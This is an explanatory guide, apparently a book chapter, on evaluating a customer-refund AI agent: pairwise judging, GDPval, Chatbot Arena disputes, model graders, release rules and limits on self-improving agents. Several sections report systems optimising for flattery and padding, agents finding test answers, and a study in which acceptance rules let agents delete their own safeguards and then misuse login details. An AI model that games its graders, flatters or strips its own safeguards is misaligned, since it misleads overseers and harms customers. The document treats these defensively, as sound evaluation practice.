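Judges can rate each output on its own using a rubric, or they can see two outputs for the same request and choose the better one, a method called pairwise preference. Choosing is often easier than deciding whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4, and it can reveal differences too small to show up on a five-point scale. It also avoids the problem that some judges score more strictly than others.

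But a preference shows only which output is better. If both versions of the refund agent wrongly turn the bereaved customer away, a judge comparing them still picks one. A judge using a rubric can fail both and record why. The shop should use a rubric to decide whether a reply is acceptable, and add pairwise comparisons to choose between two acceptable versions.

Small preferences take many comparisons to establish. Suppose the new version wins 55% of the time and the shop wants an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of comparisons it needs is

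$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 780.$$

Detecting a 60% win rate would take only about 190 comparisons, and detecting a 52% win rate would take about 4,900. These figures assume independent comparisons, so the shop needs about 780 different requests. Having three judges rate each of 260 pairs would not be enough.

### GDPval and its expert judges

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each on average. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a formatted guide to handling reservations. Experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average,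 so 780 of them would take one full-time expert about five months.

In the original study, Patwardhan and colleagues used a subset of 220 tasks and collected nine comparisons per task for each model, with three graders for each of three attempts. This gave 1,980 comparisons per model, but on only 220 tasks. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 580 independent comparisons.

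Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, when the experts rated its work as good as or better than the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. A later conference poster, also called *GDPval*, put the best model at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much as GPT-5.5 but scored lower, at 82.3%, so differences of two points probably shouldn't decide anyone's choice. If the grading stayed the same, the rise since 2025 is far too large to be noise.

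"Wins or ties" is a generous measure. If two equally skilled professionals tied in 10% of comparisons, each would score 55%, so a model that scores 50% has not quite matched them. If a tie counted as half a win, equally skilled competitors would each score exactly 50%.

The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. Each comes with full instructions and the model gets one attempt, so GDPval doesn't test whether the model would ask a client the right questions or improve a draft after criticism. OpenAI has published the prompts and reference files for the 220 tasks, so later models may have been trained on them.

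### Writing for the judges

Judges with limited time notice length, tidy headings and a warm tone at once, but they may need ten minutes to find an error such as a wrong refund deadline. Developers who use judges' ratings to select or train a system will therefore tend to improve whatever the judges notice most easily.

Suppose customers approve 80% of correct replies and 30% of incorrect ones. If the engineers correct the mistakes in 15% of all replies, approval rises by 7.5 points. If they instead add a compliment and two reassuring paragraphs to every reply, approval might rise by 10 points, whether or not the replies are correct. Engineers who keep the version with the higher rating would then choose the compliments over the corrections, even if they never intended to.

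The shop can measure the effect directly by rewriting 200 replies to be longer and friendlier without changing any facts, then having judges compare each with its original. If judges prefer the padded reply 62% of the time, the team should distrust any new version that wins by a similar margin and also writes longer replies, because padding alone could explain the win. Judges can also check a reply against the order record before they rate its tone. The shop can count how many customers write again about the same problem, because a flattering reply that leaves out the return address will do badly on that measure.

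Rating substance and presentation separately also helps. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on analytical quality but did worse on presentation. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so the winner depended partly on how much the experts valued layout.

Presentation can matter, though. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares, and a client would have been right to prefer a clean version. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to check its facts and layout and to avoid verbosity, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 points.

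### Hiding the judges and publishing the criteria

Keeping the rubric and the judges' names secret makes it harder to tailor a model's answers to them. Open-source maintainers, for instance, review code in public, so a developer who knew which of them would judge a model could train it on their past comments.

If a standard is secret, nobody outside can object to it. METR published the reasons its maintainers could give for rejecting a change, so a reader who doesn't care about coding style can discount those rejections. If the shop kept its criteria secret, a bereavement charity could not point out that they give credit for condolences but not for getting the customer the money.

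A reasonable compromise is for the organization running the suite to publish the criteria, the judges' qualifications, how it recruited and paid them, and how well they agreed with each other. It can withhold the judges' names, the requests, and the sample replies it uses to train new judges. Those replies show what earns top marks in practice, so developers could copy them.

Automatic graders should stay hidden, like the tasks in a held-out suite. OpenAI put an automatic grader for GDPval online, which helps researchers who can't afford to hire experts, but a model's score from that grader is weak evidence unless people confirm it.

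### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena lets the public do the judging. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for one and then learns which models wrote them. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 35 points therefore corresponds to a win rate of about 55%, the difference that takes about 780 direct comparisons to establish.

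Visitors constantly supply new requests, so developers can't memorise an answer key. Truong and colleagues credit the site with making its scoring rule and logs public, but note that some developers get more of its data than others. Voters are also self-selected, and nobody checks whether they can recognise a wrong answer.

In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena rating for an experimental version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference, and promised to update its own policies.

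*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published later that month, criticized Arena more broadly, alleging that it let a few large companies test many unreleased versions in private and reveal only the results they liked. It said Meta had tested the most, with 27 versions. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers can use such data to learn what Arena's voters ask and prefer.

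Arena disputed several of the paper's figures. It replied that any developer could submit unreleased models, that testing more versions than a rival was not unfair, and that it published scores only for versions the public could use. It refused to publish scores for unreleased models but agreed to revise how it chose models to show voters.

This reply is partly right, because if Arena collects new votes after a release, they remove the luck that comes from picking the best of many scores. But a company that privately tests 27 versions on Arena's voters can still find the one that suits their taste, and that version will keep pleasing similar voters after release. Its rating would then accurately measure how much Arena's voters like it, but be a poorer guide to how useful it is elsewhere.

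Arena has also statistically adjusted for the length and formatting of answers since 2024. This helps against padding but can't correct for flattery or confident mistakes, which are much harder to count.

### When a model may stand in for people

Expert judging can take more than an hour per comparison, which is too slow for daily use, so many teams use a language model instead. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes that experts write the test scenarios and scoring guides in advance and that several model judges apply them. He works for the company that makes the software for this, but having experts write reusable instructions makes sense. He also cites earlier research in which model judges favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers.

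GDPval checked such a judge by comparing its automatic grader, which is based on GPT-5, with human experts. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that tossed a coin would score 50%. The five-point gap is therefore larger than it looks, because measured from that baseline the automatic grader got only about three quarters of the way to the experts' level of agreement.

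A weighted kappa would have shown how much of the agreement was due to chance. The paper says kappa is less directly applicable because the ratings are ordered (loss, tie, win), but weighted kappa is designed for such ratings.

The grader agreed least with the experts on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits the earlier finding that models favour their own answers. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. A grader that did well on last year's models may therefore do worse on this year's. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for reasons such as the grader's lack of internet access or its inability to handle certain sounds. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says the grader is not yet reliable enough to replace the experts.

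Suppose the shop's model judge approves 78% of 2,000 new replies. The shop picks another 200 replies at random and has both the judge and people rate them. The people approve 140, or 70%, and the judge approves 158, or 79%. The judge's approval rate is therefore about 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 2,000 replies is 69%.

The correction removes the average bias but doesn't make the estimate very precise. If the judge and the people agree on 162 of the 200 replies (81%), the margin of error is about 6.2 points, compared with 6.4 for the 200 human ratings alone. The best possible weighting of the two sources would reduce it to about 5.5. In this example, the judge's 2,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 65 more human ratings would.

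A model judge is most useful for sorting. It can read every reply overnight and flag the worst ones for a person to review, and an engineer can use it to drop a clearly bad draft. Its scores may also replace human ratings if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other on the same kind of output, and if its mistakes don't favour one of the versions being compared. Checking this requires new human ratings of the version under test, because a version that engineers improved with the judge's help may have learned to produce replies that the judge rates higher than people would.

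## Using the five suites together to decide on a release

Judges' time and unseen test items are scarce, so a team can't use them on every change to a system. Tests that take few resources and stay just as useful when engineers rerun them can eliminate most of the bad versions first.

### The order of runs

Suppose the shop's engineers make 200 changes to the refund agent in a month, combine them into 12 candidates, and release one.

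| Stage | Versions a month | Suites | What each run uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 200 | Public regression | A little computing time |
| Every candidate | 12 | Visible failure cases, selection set | Computing time and some of the selection set's independence |
| Finalists | 3 | Hidden siblings, red team, human judging | Days of people's time and some of the siblings' independence |
| Chosen version | 1 | Final held-out suite | The whole suite, once anyone acts on the result |

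The final held-out run costs little money, but it comes last because the shop can use the suite for this purpose only once. If the red team found a serious breach afterwards, the engineers would have to change the agent, and the held-out score would apply to a version that the shop would never release. A failure at this last stage wastes the judges' work, but the selection set reduces that risk because it contains the same kinds of item as the final suite.

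Companies can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only the most advanced models, signatories run lighter evaluations at chosen points in development and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) relays similar advice from INESIA, the French evaluation institute. INESIA recommends starting with light tests and asking beforehand which results would change the next step. The shop can skip the judges if no score from them would change its decision.

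### Writing the release rule

The team should agree on the release rule before it sees any of the candidate's scores. The *Best Practice* of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) describes a stricter form called preregistration, in which evaluators approve the planned experiments and a draft of the results report before they start setting up the model. NAAIMES's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so each team has to set its own thresholds.

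The shop might block a release if any of these things happens:

1. On any of five items where a mistake pays out money wrongly, the agent fails more than once in twenty attempts.
2. Another regression item that the old version passes now fails, and fails again in at least two of ten reruns.
3. A recorded attack that the old version resisted now succeeds, or the live search finds a new way to make the agent overpay.
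4. The new version refuses significantly more of the harmless requests that resemble attacks.
5. The 95% interval for the change in the held-out score extends below a fall of 5 points.
6. Judges choose the new version in 43% or less of 200 comparisons.
7. Any of these results is missing.

Conditions 5 and 6 put the burden of proof on different sides. The engineers have to show that the agent hasn't become much worse at refunds, whereas an objector has to show that the replies have become less pleasant. This difference is reasonable because a wrong refund does more harm than a clumsily worded reply.

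The rule should also set the minimum gain required for each claim the shop makes about a release. The shop may say it has repaired known failures if the interval for the visible cases lies above zero. It needs the same result on the hidden siblings to say it has repaired the underlying weakness, and on the held-out suite to say the agent is better in general. A release that supports none of these claims should not ship unless it saves money.

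The rule will sometimes block a harmless change. If 60 of the 500 held-out items change their result between versions, the standard error of the change is about 1.5 points. With a limit of 3 points in condition 5, the rule would block an equally good agent about half the time. A limit of 5 points reduces this to about 10% and still catches a real fall of 5 points in 97% of cases. Conditions 1, 2, 5 and 6 together block about 15% of harmless releases. If that is too many for a shop, it should buy more held-out items rather than relax the rule after a bad result.

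Tangle, which makes software for evaluating agents, also recommends fixing the settings in advance, requiring every condition to be met, and treating missing evidence as a reason to reject. One of its checks is whether a test run used any model tokens. If it used none, the runner probably never reached the model, and the scores are meaningless.

Tangle's measure of improvement is less suitable. It takes the difference between the two versions on each item and requires the median difference to be reliably positive. On items that either pass or fail, most differences are zero, so the median stays at zero unless more than half of all items improve. A repair that fixed 19 of 40 failures would count as no improvement. Tangle uses the median because one catastrophic failure can distort a mean, but a refund shop needs to notice a catastrophic failure.

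Finally, the rule needs a named person who may override it, because no list of conditions covers every case. This person may also stop a release that meets every condition, as some of OpenAI's testers might have done with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The European Commission's chapter presumes that a company has divided responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk is not also in charge of research or products. The shop could choose its head of finance, who answers for wrong refunds. An override should include a written reason and a date for fixing the problem, and leave the failing score unchanged. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that without such records, accountability turns into justification after the fact.

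### One release with numbers

Suppose the engineers have spent a month working on the agent's recorded failures. They run fresh tests of the old and new versions on the same items, and the judges compare the two versions' replies to 200 requests.

| Suite | Items | Old version | New version | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public regression | 200 | 96% | 97% | +1 (−1 to +3) |
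| Visible failure cases | 40 | 40% | 85% | +45 (+28 to +62) |
| Hidden siblings of those cases | 100 | 40% | 47% | +7 (−3 to +17) |
| Held-out | 500 | 61.0% | 61.4% | +0.4 (−2.6 to +3.4) |
| Human preference | 200 | – | 51% | Preference between 44% and 58% |

In the regression suite, three items that used to fail now pass, and one that used to pass now fails. The newly failing item passes all ten reruns, so its failure was probably due to chance. The other five failures occur in both versions. They don't block this release, but an item that the agent usually fails doesn't belong in a regression suite.

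The new version passes 19 of the visible failure cases that the old version failed, and fails one that the old version passed, which is far more than chance would explain. The old version passes 40% of these cases because many recorded failures happen only some of the time.

The siblings are the most informative part of the table. Both sets started at 40%, so the siblings were no harder for the old version and had just as much room to improve. The visible cases gained 38 points more than the siblings, with a margin of error of about 20, so the engineers have repaired the cases they read much more thoroughly than the weakness behind them. The siblings' 7-point gain could be chance. Since the reviewers wrote two or three siblings for each failure, the 100 results aren't fully independent, and the true interval is wider than the table shows.

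On the held-out suite, 31 items newly pass and 29 newly fail. The shop can't claim general progress from this, but it can't rule it out either, because the interval reaches a gain of 3.4 points. Establishing a true gain of 0.4 points would take about 59,000 items. Even a complete repair might barely move this score. If split claims make up 1% of the held-out items, fixing all of them adds at most 1 point, so the shop also needs siblings.

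The judges chose the new version 102 times out of 200, or 51%. This is compatible with no difference between the versions, or with a preference of several points in either direction.

If the red team finds no new breach and refusals of harmless requests don't rise, none of the conditions blocks the release. The shop may then say that it has repaired most of 40 known failures, but not that it has fixed split claims or built a better agent. It should release the new version, because customers who repeat the recorded cases will get better results and nothing else has measurably got worse. But the engineers should keep the problem open, because the agent still fails 53% of the siblings. They should also build the $100 limit into the refund tool.

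Tangle would reject this version because the gap between the scores on readable and hidden items has grown from 0 points in the old version to 38 in the new one. That is a good reason to refuse the broader claims, but rejecting the release would leave customers with an agent that fails most of the recorded cases.

### Why an average would mislead

If the shop counts the old version's preference score as 50%, the average of the five percentages rises from 57.4% to 68.3%. Nine of those 11 points come from 40 items that the engineers had read. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the agent had improved a great deal.

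An average also lets a gain on one suite offset a serious failure on another. If the update had broken six identity-check items as well, the regression score would have fallen by 3 points and the average by only 0.6. NAAIMES recommends average scores for assessing typical performance and worst-case scores for assessing risk, and both matter when deciding on a release.

The percentages also measure different kinds of things. Human preference compares the new version with the old one, so its baseline resets to 50% with every release and it can't show how much quality has accumulated across releases. The pass rate on visible failures depends on which failures the shop happened to record. If staff add 40 new unsolved failures, the rate will halve without any change in the agent.

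### When suites disagree

Most disagreements have at least two plausible causes, one in the agent and one in the tests.

| Disagreement | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Regression steady, held-out score falls | The regression suite misses an ability that got worse, or the hosting service was faulty that day | Rerun both versions side by side; group the new failures by ability |
| Held-out score rises, regression falls | The change helps some tasks and harms others, or old tests demand behaviour the shop no longer wants | A reviewer compares each failed item with the current refund policy |
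| Held-out score jumps, nothing else moves | Items leaked, the agent found answers during the run, or it gained an ability the other suites don't test | Read the access logs and transcripts; test both versions on newly written items |
| Held-out score rises, judges prefer the old version | The grader misses something people value, or judges dislike a harmless change of style | Judges rate correctness and presentation separately |
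| Judges prefer the new version, held-out score falls | Replies are longer or more flattering, or they improved in ways the grader can't measure | Judges check the order record first; compare replies of similar length |
| Recorded attacks fail, live search finds more breaches | Engineers blocked the recorded wording only, or the red team got better | Run the same live search on the old version |
| Fewer breaches, more complaints about refusals | The agent refuses anything suspicious, or more dishonest customers are complaining | Run the harmless twins; check a random sample of refusals |
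| Every suite improves, wrong refunds increase | The suites miss a common kind of request, or the shop has more customers | Calculate wrong refunds per 1,000 claims; test both versions on recent claims |

Running the old version again under the same conditions resolves several of these cases, so the shop should keep that version available for some time after each release. This also lets it roll back. For the final held-out suite, the reviewers should run these extra tests and tell the engineers only what they need to know.

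### Moving items between suites

Items can move from hidden to readable suites, but not back:

- A successful attack joins the visible failure cases, and a reviewer writes hidden siblings for it.
- A repaired failure joins the regression suite when the agent passes it reliably.
- A final held-out item can serve in the selection set for later releases, and the shop may publish it when it retires.
- An item that an engineer, a training set or the agent's stored memory has contained never returns to the held-out suite. Rewriting it only produces a sibling.

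Before publishing a retired item, the reviewer should check whether the held-out suite still contains near-copies of it. If the shop made ten versions of one complaint, it should publish all ten or none.

Nobody should remove an item because the new version failed it. The new version passed 307 of the 500 held-out items. If the engineers persuaded a reviewer to drop ten of its failures as unfair, its score would rise from 61.4% to 62.7%, a gain three times as large as the month's real one. Some items are faulty, so a reviewer who doesn't know which version failed an item should decide whether it is. The shop should then remove the faulty items from both versions' scores.

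NAAIMES suggests numbering evaluations like software. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second when something is added or adjusted, and the third when a bug is corrected. Readers can then tell which scores they can compare, although even a corrected bug can change a score by more than a release does. The shop should rerun the old version whenever a correction affects a result.

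A new grader needs a similar check. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests scoring the same frozen systems with the old and new graders and comparing both with a protected reference. The shop can do this by regrading 200 stored replies and having people judge the ones where the graders disagree.

### Retiring a whole suite

A held-out suite is no longer useful when most of the agent's remaining failures come from faults in the tests. Suppose the agent passes 485 of 500 items and a reviewer finds that ten of the 15 failed items have wrong answer keys. That leaves only five sound items on which the agent can still improve, so the shop needs a harder suite.

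The shop should also retire and replace a whole suite when it can't tell how much of it leaked, for example when someone copied an unknown part of the folder to a shared drive. If it knows that an engineer opened only 12 items, it can replace just those 12.

A suite can also go out of date without leaking. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, a suite that only tests refunds for kettles and furniture no longer represents its customers, and a good score may no longer predict that wrong refunds will be rare. Signatories of the EU code promise to update their reports to the regulator when something seriously undermines the evidence that test results carry over to real use. The shop should likewise check once a year whether its scores still predict anything and whether any decision depended on them.

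It helps to run the old and new suites together on at least two versions of the agent before switching. The two suites will give different scores, and without this overlap the team couldn't tell whether a lower score came from a harder suite or a worse agent. The team seldom needs to retire a whole regression suite, because it can replace outdated items one at a time.

### Agents that propose their own improvements

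RSEA, the agent that rewrites its own advice, shows that software can also propose the changes. Such an agent can try hundreds of versions overnight, so it will find weaknesses in the tests much sooner than engineers would. The shop therefore has to decide what the agent may edit.

| Part | What the improving agent may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions and skills | Edit a copy and submit it as a candidate | The release rule |
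| Safety instructions | Suggest changes | The person who may override the rule |
| Public regression and visible failure tests | Read them and suggest new ones, but not change or delete any | A reviewer |
| Hidden items and their results | Nothing | Reviewers |
| Graders | Suggest changes that stay inactive until approval | A reviewer, after regrading old outputs |
| Release rule, logs and access rights | Nothing | The shop's management |

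*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of such systems, recommends protecting the logs from the agent as strictly as the graders and tests. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a working system with similar limits. It rejects any edit to a protected file before grading starts. It also holds back any change to itself that produces an unusually large gain until a person has looked at it. This is sensible because a sudden jump often means the agent has found the answers. A person must normally approve each new evaluator, but an autonomous mode replaces that person with automatic checks, and a shop that pays out money should leave that mode off.

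Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes releasing a new version of a self-improving agent only if it improves enough on held-out tasks, stays safe, adds no unapproved permissions and is easy to roll back. The agent cannot control the thresholds or tests in this design, which Yang has not built.

The agent shouldn't choose how many items to test itself on either. According to *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent left to itself tries a handful of tasks and treats chance results as meaningful. The paper's system makes paired comparisons, often on only the first few steps of each task, so it can test many more tasks with the same resources. The shop could use the first few steps to check whether the agent asks for identification, but not whether it pays the right amount at the end.

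Even a good statistical rule can let an agent remove its own safeguards. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) started with agents whose instructions contained four overlapping safeguards, such as one against using another person's login details. At each step, a program proposed deleting one safeguard, and an acceptance rule compared the agent with and without it on a batch of tasks, usually 40.

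When the safeguards hardly affected task success, a rule that accepted any higher score let through 48% of safeguard deletions and left the agent unprotected in five of six runs. A rule that required a statistically significant gain let through only 4% and never left the agent unprotected. In a second environment, some safeguards used up steps the agent needed for its task, so deleting them really raised its score. There the significance rule left the agent unprotected in 7 of 12 runs with the main model. Larger batches made this worse, because a bigger test makes it easier to show that a deletion helps. At one setting, none of the six agents tested on 20 tasks at a time lost their protection, but all six tested on 40 did.

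Testing for harm only partly solves the problem. One acceptance rule checked every risky task in its batches but still allowed three safeguard deletions, because the remaining safeguard prevented most harm. The final agent misused login details in 2.5% of runs. When So and colleagues gave a weaker model the same instructions, it misused login details in 57.5% of runs.

In the study, forbidding edits to safety instructions kept the overlapping protection, as did testing each new version with one safeguard removed at a time. The shop could switch off the refund tool's $100 limit in a sandbox and see whether the instructions alone still prevent overpayment. In 393 of the 411 runs, the program proposed deletions by design, so the study shows what acceptance rules let through, not how often a real agent would try to delete a safeguard.

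*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that no automatic acceptance rule can always be right if proposals can depend on its decision. The proof uses a self-referential change that predicts the rule's verdict on itself, and is harmful if the rule accepts it and helpful if the rule rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. The theorem doesn't show how often such cases occur, so it is a reason to keep checking real refunds after a release, but not to give up the rule.

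Developers of a self-improving agent may also be tempted to make claims about the process that improved it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes these from claims about the final system. If the agent's overnight rewriting produces a better version once, the shop knows only that this version is better. To claim that the method works, the shop has to repeat the whole process from the same starting point and test each result on unseen items. To claim that the agent has become better at *improving itself*, it needs a further experiment, in which an early and a late version of the improver start from the same agent with the same budget.

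Few researchers provide this evidence. Of 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, 60% tested on tasks not used for selection, but only 22% tested the results of two or more complete reruns. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, four made the matched comparison.

### What to disclose about hidden suites

Readers who can't see a suite need enough information to judge whether its score means anything. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, published by ISED, asks evaluators for at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. When the data must stay private, evaluators should explain how they built and validated it, describe its contents and, if possible, publish synthetic examples. For the held-out refund suite, a report should include:

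- the decision that the suite informs and the kinds of customer it represents;
- who wrote the items, when, and how many a second expert checked;
- the number of items in each category, and how many are related to each other;
- a few invented items that never belonged to the suite;
- everyone who has had access, including outside services that received the prompts;
- the number of earlier runs and what the developers learned from each;
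- the exact version of the agent, the company that hosted its model, and all settings;
- the type and version of each grader, and how often it agreed with people;
- the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the confidence intervals;
- the number of other candidates tested, and every item or run left out, with reasons;
- any sign that the agent cheated or recognised that it was being tested;
- who paid for the suite, who owns it, and whether anyone overrode the release rule.

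ISED's own list omits earlier runs, but readers need to know about them because a score from the first run is much better evidence than one from the fiftieth. NAAIMES comes closer to covering them, since it asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded. It also recommends keeping full logs of the tests and of any model that graded them. Its guidance covers only automated evaluations, so the shop can't rely on it alone.

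ISED also asks evaluators to state the prompt and version of any model used as a judge. Since automatic graders should stay hidden, the shop should publish only the judge's version and how closely its grades match people's, and show the prompt to an auditor.

What each reader sees depends on their role. ISED distinguishes the public, trusted parties such as governments, and the developers of the tested system, who may need detailed findings to fix it. For the shop, the public might learn that the red team found two ways to get an excessive refund, an auditor could read both attacks, and the engineers would get whatever they need to stop them.

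The EU code makes a similar distinction. Signatories give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, all evaluation results relevant to understanding the most serious risks, and explain how they ran and scored each test. They also explain why they decided to proceed and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The shop could copy this last requirement by stating that its approval ends if it raises the refund limit above $100. Where a public version is necessary, signatories publish only a summary, and may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

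For each relevant evaluation, signatories also provide at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs. A regulator can see from five examples what the test looks like, but needs more to check its quality. If 10% of the items are faulty, a random sample of five has a 41% chance of including a faulty one, compared with 96% for a sample of 30. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and an auditor of the shop's suite should ask for more too.

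The code's signatories also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission, which protects the evaluators' hidden items. The evaluators still have to trust the company to keep that promise, so they should report whether they relied on it or ran the model on a computer the company couldn't read.
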